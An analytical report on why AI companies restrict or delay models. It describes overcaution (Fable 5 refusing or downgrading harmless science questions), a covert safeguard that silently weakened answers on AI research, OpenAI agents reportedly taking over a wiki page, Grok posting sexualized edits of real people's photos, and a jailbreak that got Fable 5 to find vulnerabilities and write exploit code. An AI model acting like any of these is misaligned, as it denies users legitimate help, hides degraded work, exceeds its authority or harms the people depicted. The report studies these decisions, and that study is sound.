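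Silicon Canals reported that when journalists tried the model, even "What are mitochondria" was routed to Opus 4.8, as were basic questions about cancer and vaccines. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that the switch could happen on his first message in a new session. One possible reason is that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory and files, so a disease researcher's files could set off a classifier before he asked anything about disease.

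### How often Fable 5 switched models

Anthropic calls it a fallback when Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model. Published fallback rates range from under 5 percent to nearly 100 percent, mostly because they count different things. Apart from Anthropic's own figure, the table uses results collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

| Source | What it counted | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
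|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a broad set of tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks done without supervision | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Most users rarely ask about biology or hacking, so the average over all sessions is low. The tests contain far more science than everyday conversations, and the Vals AI figure covers only the subjects that Anthropic meant to block.

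Two of the conflicting reports are mistaken. Silicon Canals quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards triggered in "more than 95%" of sessions, but the announcement says that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. The headline in The Executive Brief suggests that Fable 5 blocked the greeting "Hello" in just under 5 percent of sessions, but Anthropic's figure covers every kind of request.

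Anthropic's figure is not a rate of false refusals either, because it includes an unspecified number of requests that the company was right to block. It also doesn't show how much more refusals affected some subjects than others. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A company that tracked only its overall average could easily miss how much refusals affected scientists.

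### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that would weaken its help with some work on building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and safety. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, not counting the separate blocks on biology and hacking.

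AI researchers objected to the policy within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, calling it "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that the policy would slow research on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

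Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. It said that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests do, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can test it repeatedly until they find a way past it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower, which allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

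If that is right, hiding the limits reduced the number of false refusals, but it also meant that people whose answers were weakened would not know. A researcher who sees a notice can complain or use another company's model, whereas one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame the idea being tested. Anthropic described the policy in its own system card, so it can hardly have expected to keep it secret, but the individual losses would still have been almost impossible to notice.

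Protecting its lead over competitors would be a clearer motive for Anthropic than fear of blame for a harmful answer, because few people would trace a rival's progress in AI to help from Claude. The company said it was concerned that the limits would otherwise depend on its terms of use, which the most reckless developers would ignore. The limits could both address that concern and protect Anthropic's lead.

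### The June export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern.

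The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad.

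Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much less capable model. On this evidence, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers with access to the report could repeat the comparison.

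Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier makes more sense as a concession to get Fable 5 back than as a response to the danger in the report, because an attacker could get the same help from other models. For most users, a few more false refusals were better than no access to the model, so Anthropic's decision may have been right for them as well as for the company. Legal pressure explains the decision better than ordinary reputational fear does, since the public had not demanded the change and many of Anthropic's customers wanted the opposite.

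The government may have had a better reason than it gave. A minor bypass found in the first three days could have been a sign that more serious ones would follow, and officials might have wanted time to check. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes the suspension look harder to justify in hindsight, though officials may not have had those results when they gave the order.

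Anthropic also proposed that companies judge jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what people can already do with other tools. That standard would give a company a reason to leave a harmless bypass alone. Without such a standard, a company may have to respond to every bypass that officials or journalists hear about, making its classifiers stricter each time.

### The August update and later models

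Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August. It reported on August 7 that, in its tests, a new classifier had reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help healthcare workers with clinical tasks. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research.

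Most of the blocks the update removed were probably false refusals by Anthropic's own standards, since the company says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. But "generally" is vague, and Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests either version missed, so some of the reduction could have come from accepting more risk.

If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 until the August classifier was ready, every user would have gone without the model for two months. Launching in June limited most of the loss to people with questions about biology, chemistry or hacking, who could still use Opus 4.8. The broad block was therefore probably better than a delay. Launching in June with the August classifier would have been better still, if Anthropic could have finished it by then by assigning more people to it earlier.

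Anthropic's treatment of its other models provides some evidence about its motives. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 does not pass biology questions to a weaker model, because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. The more capable Opus 5.5 does pass dual-use questions to a weaker model. An alarming answer about a virus would look equally bad from any of the three, so if Anthropic cared only about its reputation, it would have little reason to relax the rules for Opus 5. The pattern fits concern about real danger better, although a more capable model could also cause a bigger scandal.

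False refusals remain common in other subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks, even with the newer Fable 5.2. The company also charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology, to discourage repeated testing of the safeguards. It says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges, but a biologist may still have to pay when the safeguards block a harmless question.

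The dispute over AI research resumed in November. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, Pearl (2026) reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not weaken answers when users ask about AI research. He said it had instead limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, such as writing low-level programs for AI chips.

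That kind of limit produces no refusal and no notice, so tests that count refusals will miss it. Users can detect it only by comparing Claude's work with another model's. Schirano had already built a tool that sent his research tasks to other models instead.

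## When caution is punished and release rewarded

Schirano could send his research tasks to other models because other companies offered them. When customers can leave that easily, a company loses business by being cautious, and if it loses enough, fear of blame no longer makes it hold products back.

The earlier formula for the release threshold assumed that withholding a product costs the company nothing. If it costs an amount *D*, in lost customers or bad press, the company does better by releasing whenever

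*p* < (*B* + *D*) / (*B* + *kH*).

With a benefit of 1, a harm of 9 and a blame ratio of 5, the threshold is 2.2 percent when *D* is 0, 5 percent when *D* is 1.3, and 10 percent when *D* is 3.6. A decision-maker who weighs harm and benefit equally also has a threshold of 10 percent, so when *D* is above 3.6, the company takes more risk than is good for society, even though it still gives harm five times the weight of benefit.

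A rival's product usually raises *D*, because people can see what they are missing and where to get it. But it also reduces what society gains from a second product. If the rival already provides half of the benefit, society's threshold falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. Competition can therefore make a company more willing to take risks even as society has less to gain from them.

*D* can also grow when the people who lose out organize, as AIDS activists did outside the FDA, or when a company's caution looks political or self-serving.

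### Google after ChatGPT

Google's leaders defended their caution to staff in December 2022. Later that month, the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), the company feared that people would use the chatbot instead of its search engine, and was greatly expanding its efforts to catch up. It also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, as Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

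Google's chatbot was no less likely to insult or mislead people than it had been a few weeks earlier. But waiting had become riskier, because ChatGPT threatened the search business that Google's caution was meant to protect.

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard suggested discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a 9-year-old. It said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so years before. Olson (2023) reported in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value on February 8.

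The mistake harmed nobody, and it probably doesn't account for the whole loss. Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023) also blames a disappointing company event and investors' worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just added OpenAI's technology to its search engine. The shares fell by as much as 9 percent during the day, about seven times the average loss that Celeny and colleagues found after a data breach. Investors probably took the error as a sign that Google was behind, so it made Google look both careless and slow. The shares had recovered by May.

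Google's staff were unhappy too. Mollman (2023) reports in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that at a meeting in March, one employee called the demonstration "demoralizing" and another said that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, pointing to Google's long history of work on AI. Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, replied that it had not launched yet and that Google was still testing it. Three months earlier, employees had asked whether Google had missed its chance by waiting. The two complaints are compatible, since a company that waits too long may then have to rush.

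By late 2025, OpenAI had a leading product to defend and Google was the challenger. Goldman (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 did so well that Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and promised in a memo that a new reasoning model would come within a week. OpenAI still responded by speeding up, as Google had when it was in that position.

Google fell behind again in 2026. In May, it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month, but it missed that date and another in July. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to give coding ability enough priority. *Google’s Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that others told Axios low morale was slowing releases, though Google denied this. Meta's Alexandr Wang posted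 "Gemini who?" when Google released some smaller models instead.

Nobody in these accounts attributes the delay to caution, but it still shows what a cautious company would face, because outsiders see only that the model is late. Google had also promised a release date, which it had not done for LaMDA, and that made the lost benefit easy to notice.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Companies have also removed smaller precautions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each three times. They looked for explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from the 2022 models and 0.97 percent of those from the 2025 models.

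The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But disclaimers also declined among OpenAI's later models, to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. For questions about medical images, the study reports a fall from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure seems too low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type, and averaging the published rates for all four 2025 models gives about 10 percent.

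The models still told people to see a doctor, advice that Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1 percent contained neither that advice nor a disclaimer. One of the models, Grok 3, gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, but here 89 percent of its answers told the patient to see a doctor without waiting for the symptoms to get worse. These patients had undiagnosed symptoms, which call for a doctor more often than general medical questions do.

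Other studies suggest that how often a model gives disclaimers depends heavily on the wording of the question. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9 percent of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found almost none in late-2024 versions of the same model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of answers to written questions about back pain and 28 percent of answers about images. The decline is therefore well supported for disclaimers on one set of questions, but it may not apply to medical caution in general.

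Better models are one possible explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that models gave fewer disclaimers when they interpreted medical images more accurately, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models are more accurate and also face more competition, so the correlation can't separate the two causes. Companies may also have come to see medical answers as less risky. The researchers ran their tests between February and April 2025, after more than two years of heavy public use and before the first widely reported lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's death.

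In 2022, disclaimers didn't closely match the danger of the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of answers about medication safety, where a mistake can kill. Fear of scandal could explain the difference, since a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal person makes a more alarming story than a missed drug interaction. By 2025, though, disclaimers had nearly disappeared from answers about mental health too.

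A disclaimer mostly protects the company, since the medical advice is the same with or without it. If fear of blame had remained strong, companies should have been slow to give up such an easy defense. They seem instead to have kept the advice to see a doctor, which can help the patient, and dropped a sentence that many users find tiresome. Competition for users could well explain that choice, but so could the permanent notice on the chatbot's page, which already warns users about mistakes. The researchers accessed the models through a programming interface, where no such notice appears. No company has explained the change, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine its cause.

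### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint centers on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

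The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers throughout the United States. A subscriber who gets a better model a few months late has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but a class action can combine millions of such losses into one large claim. A forgone benefit can therefore be expensive for a company even if no single customer would complain about it.

The suit challenges an alleged agreement between companies rather than caution itself. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and say they don't oppose asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. Four plaintiffs and their lawyers are weak evidence of what customers in general want, and the suit's allegation doesn't establish that any agreement existed.

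A company that slows down alone, however, may lose customers. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic had already responded to that pressure in February by revising its safety policy. Cravath (2026) reported that the company would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous work by itself if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that arranges for its rivals to slow down too may face a lawsuit. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver to allow safety talks, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption.

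### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had already suffered a much larger penalty. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude could not yet do such work reliably.

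On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". He said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, and told defense contractors to stop doing business with it.

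The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the immediate effects. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the FDA. Anthropic feared that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though the court temporarily blocked them in March.

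It is less clear that the government was punishing restraint. In August, the court ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The same two limits had applied for two years, and in that time the department gave Anthropic a security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials also kept negotiating after the punishment. On the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, an under secretary wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

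If the court is right, a company that quietly kept the same limits might have lost only a contract. But the dispute would not have happened without the limits, so Anthropic's restraint was at least part of the cause. Officials' interpretation of that restraint also mattered. The department complained in its memorandum that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its "own public relations", which made the company's caution seem self-serving as well as political.

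The government's lawyers also brought up an incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude wrongly refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent. Most people who run into a false refusal have no way to penalize the company, but a government agency is a far more powerful customer.

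On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

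### Grok's sexualized images

In January 2026, about six weeks before he punished Anthropic, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. Grok's maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, was then in a scandal. Since late December, users of Musk's social network, X, had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and Grok had been posting the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

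Few harms from AI are easier to see or trace, because the images appeared under Grok's name and the victims could identify themselves. Reputational asymmetry therefore predicts that X would withdraw the feature quickly and broadly, as Google did when it paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. Instead, Musk at first joked about the trend. On January 9, X made image generation through Grok's replies a paid feature, available only to subscribers, but left other ways to make the images. X did not say until January 14 that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

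By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation and California's attorney general had announced another. The timing suggests that xAI acted more because of government pressure than embarrassment. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the restrictions took effect, it still produced sexualized images in most attempts, even when the journalists said that the person in the photograph had not consented.

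Usage does not seem to have fallen. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January. That gain of 3.8 percentage points compares with an average of about 1.1 points a month over the preceding 11 months, when its share rose from 1.9 percent. Grok might have grown even faster without the scandal, and X's heavy promotion of it could hide some lost users. Still, users did not leave in large enough numbers to teach xAI to be more careful. The company also announced $20 billion in new investment on January 6, although investors had probably committed most of it before the scandal grew.

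Musk had unusual freedom to ignore criticism, since he controlled both xAI and the network where Grok's images spread. He had also marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. Criticism that it was too permissive was unlikely to drive away people who had chosen it for that reason, and the publicity may have attracted others. How much a harm damages a company's reputation therefore depends on what customers and investors want from the company, as well as on how visible the harm is.

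The scandal may have made OpenAI more cautious than it made xAI, because it alarmed OpenAI's investors about adult mode, a text-only feature that could not have produced such images.

### Whether caution sells

The best evidence that customers reward restraint comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled from one day to the next.

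Some of those people may have been reacting to President Trump or to OpenAI's timing, and others may have heard of Claude for the first time. A free download brings in little money compared with the business contracts that Anthropic feared losing. The limits also don't inconvenience ordinary users, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to run a weapon.

People are less enthusiastic about caution that affects their own work, as OpenAI's watermark survey and the complaints about Fable 5 showed. Customers who like a company for refusing to help the government watch them may still object when it refuses their own requests.

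Some employees give up good jobs over a company's lack of restraint. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal, Nolan reports. A group of DeepMind's London staff started a union campaign. Axios' sources said the deal came up often in exit interviews.

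Google disputes that people left in large numbers because of the deal. According to The Next Web, it told Axios that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that more than 90 percent of people offered AI jobs accepted. Better pay and shares at rival companies also drew people away. Two of Google's best-known researchers left in the same week in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, which had signed a deal much like Google's.

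## Whether reputation or expected value explains the decisions

Anthropic lost government business over its limits on Claude and gained downloads, but neither result shows why it set those limits. Written safety policies are more direct evidence of what AI companies intend to consider when they decide whether to release a model.

### What the written rules count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. If a model has one of these abilities, the company may release it only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides.

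The process doesn't require anyone to estimate what users lose while they wait. The framework's closest instruction is that the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's leaders therefore have as much room to weigh bad press informally as they do to weigh the benefits of a release.

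The framework does consider marginal risk, but partly against an old baseline. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning people could not cause the same harm with only tools like those available in 2021 and no advanced AI. By that standard, a model can count as dangerous even if several rivals already offer the same help.

Rivals matter more when OpenAI decides how strong its safeguards must be. If another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

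Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to an expected-value calculation. Its stated aim is that the benefits of Anthropic's models should exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on catastrophic risks that explains whether and why the benefits justify them. If Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose a high risk, it must also compare itself with competitors, analyze the benefits of continuing, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

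However, under this policy Anthropic considers benefits only as reasons to accept a risk. It doesn't have to estimate what people lose when it withholds a model or when its classifiers block harmless requests. It may also count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit, which a company can easily overrate.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed how its policy accounts for competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and it has yet to match them. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that cared only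 about social expected value could make the same argument, because withholding a model prevents little if others release something similar, but so could a company that didn't want to lose customers.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists nine companies whose policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities. One is Google DeepMind, whose Frontier Safety Framework also covers the security of model weights. These thresholds determine when a company must add protection, but not whether it also weighs benefits or what it does when a rival releases first.

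A limit on harm can give a different answer from an expected-value calculation. Suppose a company releases any product whose expected harm, *p* × *H*, is below 0.3 and withholds the rest. The product from the earlier examples, with a benefit of 1, a harm of 9 and a 5 percent risk, has an expected harm of 0.45. The company withholds it, although society would gain 0.50 on average from its release. A trivial product with a benefit of 0.1, the same possible harm and a 3 percent risk has an expected harm of 0.27. The company releases it, and society loses 0.17 on average.

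A company might still limit harm regardless of benefits for reasons unrelated to blame. Staff who want to launch a product can exaggerate its benefits, and such a limit gives them fewer ways to argue for the launch. The limit isn't an expected-value calculation, but it doesn't prove that the company is protecting its reputation.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

If a company acts out of fear for its reputation, its caution should follow publicity and be greatest for harms that people can easily trace to it. This caution should persist when marginal risk is low, because a victim's family will blame the chatbot that answered even if ten other chatbots would have given the same answer. Companies with more to lose should also be more cautious than others with similar products.

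A company guided by social expected value should instead become more cautious as harm becomes larger or more likely, no matter who would be blamed. It should respond to private test results as readily as to news stories. Its restrictions should ease as safeguards improve and as rivals catch up. In April 2026, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay concentrated in a few American laboratories for long. If that is right and expected value is the motive, restrictions on models with that ability should be temporary.

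Legal pressure should produce restrictions that begin or end with court rulings, government orders and new laws, and that differ between countries. A company moved by law alone would also do no more than the law requires. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union, it said that its Preparedness Framework included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). But a company may exceed current law in the hope of avoiding a stricter one.

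If a company is short of computing capacity, we would expect it to raise prices or limit use of a model for all purposes, and to lift the limits when it gets more chips. If it wants publicity, we would expect it to announce its restraint prominently, emphasize how powerful the product is, and prefer kinds of restraint that lose it few sales.

Caution can also improve a company's reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in that practice when it led candidates to turn them down. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and the media. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to be cautious even about releases that nobody would blame it for, although Amodei adds that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead to be cautious.

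### Nine decisions compared

The table applies seven of these predictions to nine decisions. "Unknown" includes cases that did not really test a prediction, such as a model whose marginal risk was never clearly low. The legal column counts only legal steps taken, so it misses fear of future lawsuits.

| Decision | Reputation: public harm prompted it | Reputation: it persisted when marginal risk was low | Expected value: private evidence prompted it | Expected value: it eased as safeguards improved | Law: a legal step began or ended it | Cost: capacity limited it | Publicity: the company stressed the product's power |
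|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release | Not met | Met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| LaMDA, held back | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| Gemini, pictures of people paused | Met | Met | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted | Not met | Unknown | Met | Met | Not met | Unknown | Met |
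| Training pause after the Hugging Face break-in | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| GPT-6 Astra, delayed | Not met | Unknown | Met | Met | Not met | Unknown | Met |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | Not met | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| Adult mode, shelved | Met | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| Fable 5, stricter hacking classifier | Not met | Met | Not met | Unknown | Met | Not met | Not met |

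Expected value best explains the decisions about the 2026 models that could hack, and Astra is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that recent internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. Outsiders could not have known this until OpenAI told them. The restrictions then eased as the safeguards improved. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

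The reputational explanation is strongest for the two consumer features. Google paused Gemini's pictures after public ridicule, including pictures that posed no added danger. OpenAI knew about the risks of adult mode in January and still planned to launch it, but changed course after investors objected. For Fable 5's hacking classifier, the legal explanation is clearly the strongest, because Anthropic tightened the classifier to end a government order even though its own tests had found almost no added risk.

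Three decisions fit the prediction that caution persists when marginal risk is low, but two of them have other explanations. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-2 as practice for later models, and Anthropic was responding to the government. Only Gemini's pause points mainly to fear of blame. The private-evidence column has a similar weakness, because a company that cares only about its image should also act on tests that predict a scandal. The table is therefore much stronger evidence against the explanation that companies were reacting to scandal than against the explanation that they were trying to avoid blame in advance.

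The pause after the Hugging Face break-in supports both explanations, since it followed a public accident as well as private tests of Astra.

#### Comparisons between companies and harms

The remaining predictions compare one harm or company with another, so no single decision can test them. The evidence that companies are more cautious about harms that can be traced to them is fairly strong. Companies' investor reports mentioned the relevant danger for most system failures but almost never for harms to society as a whole. Meta withdrew Galactica within days over absurd answers, while Character.AI took 20 months to ban open-ended chat for minors after a user's death.

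OpenAI's framework follows the same pattern. In 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework's tracked dangers because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The framework also requires that a tracked harm be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow change in what millions of people believe would not easily meet those criteria, and it would be hard to trace to OpenAI. But such a change would also be hard to measure in a laboratory, so OpenAI may have had a practical reason to exclude persuasion. The company said it would handle persuasion through other policies and its investigations of misuse.

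The evidence is mixed on whether companies with more to lose are more cautious. Google's caution over LaMDA fits the prediction, but OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 and xAI's slow response to the Grok scandal do not. OpenAI has become more cautious as it has grown, but its models have also become more dangerous.

Anthropic's biology safeguards are the best test of whether caution increases with the danger. They are looser for Opus 5 than for the company's more capable models, which supports the expected-value explanation better than the reputational one.

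A more recent decision could provide a cleaner test. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If expected value explains the pause, Anthropic should be able to name the protections it is waiting for, and the pause should end when they are ready. If the pause ends because a rival launches a better model, competition would more likely explain its timing. Amodei was also promoting new AI legislation that month, so political influence is another possible motive.

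### What the public record leaves out

Companies choose much of the information that outsiders can compare. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. By then, OpenAI had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in and of Astra's abilities. An outsider who relied on those accounts would have overestimated how much the company was revealing.

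Registers of AI incidents don't solve this problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three registers and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. It used one news article for each entry and did not check whether companies kept their promises. Its categories separate restrictions and other corrective steps from denial, which can protect a company's reputation without making anyone safer. But a product that a company quietly abandoned would never reach a register, because no journalist would have written about it.

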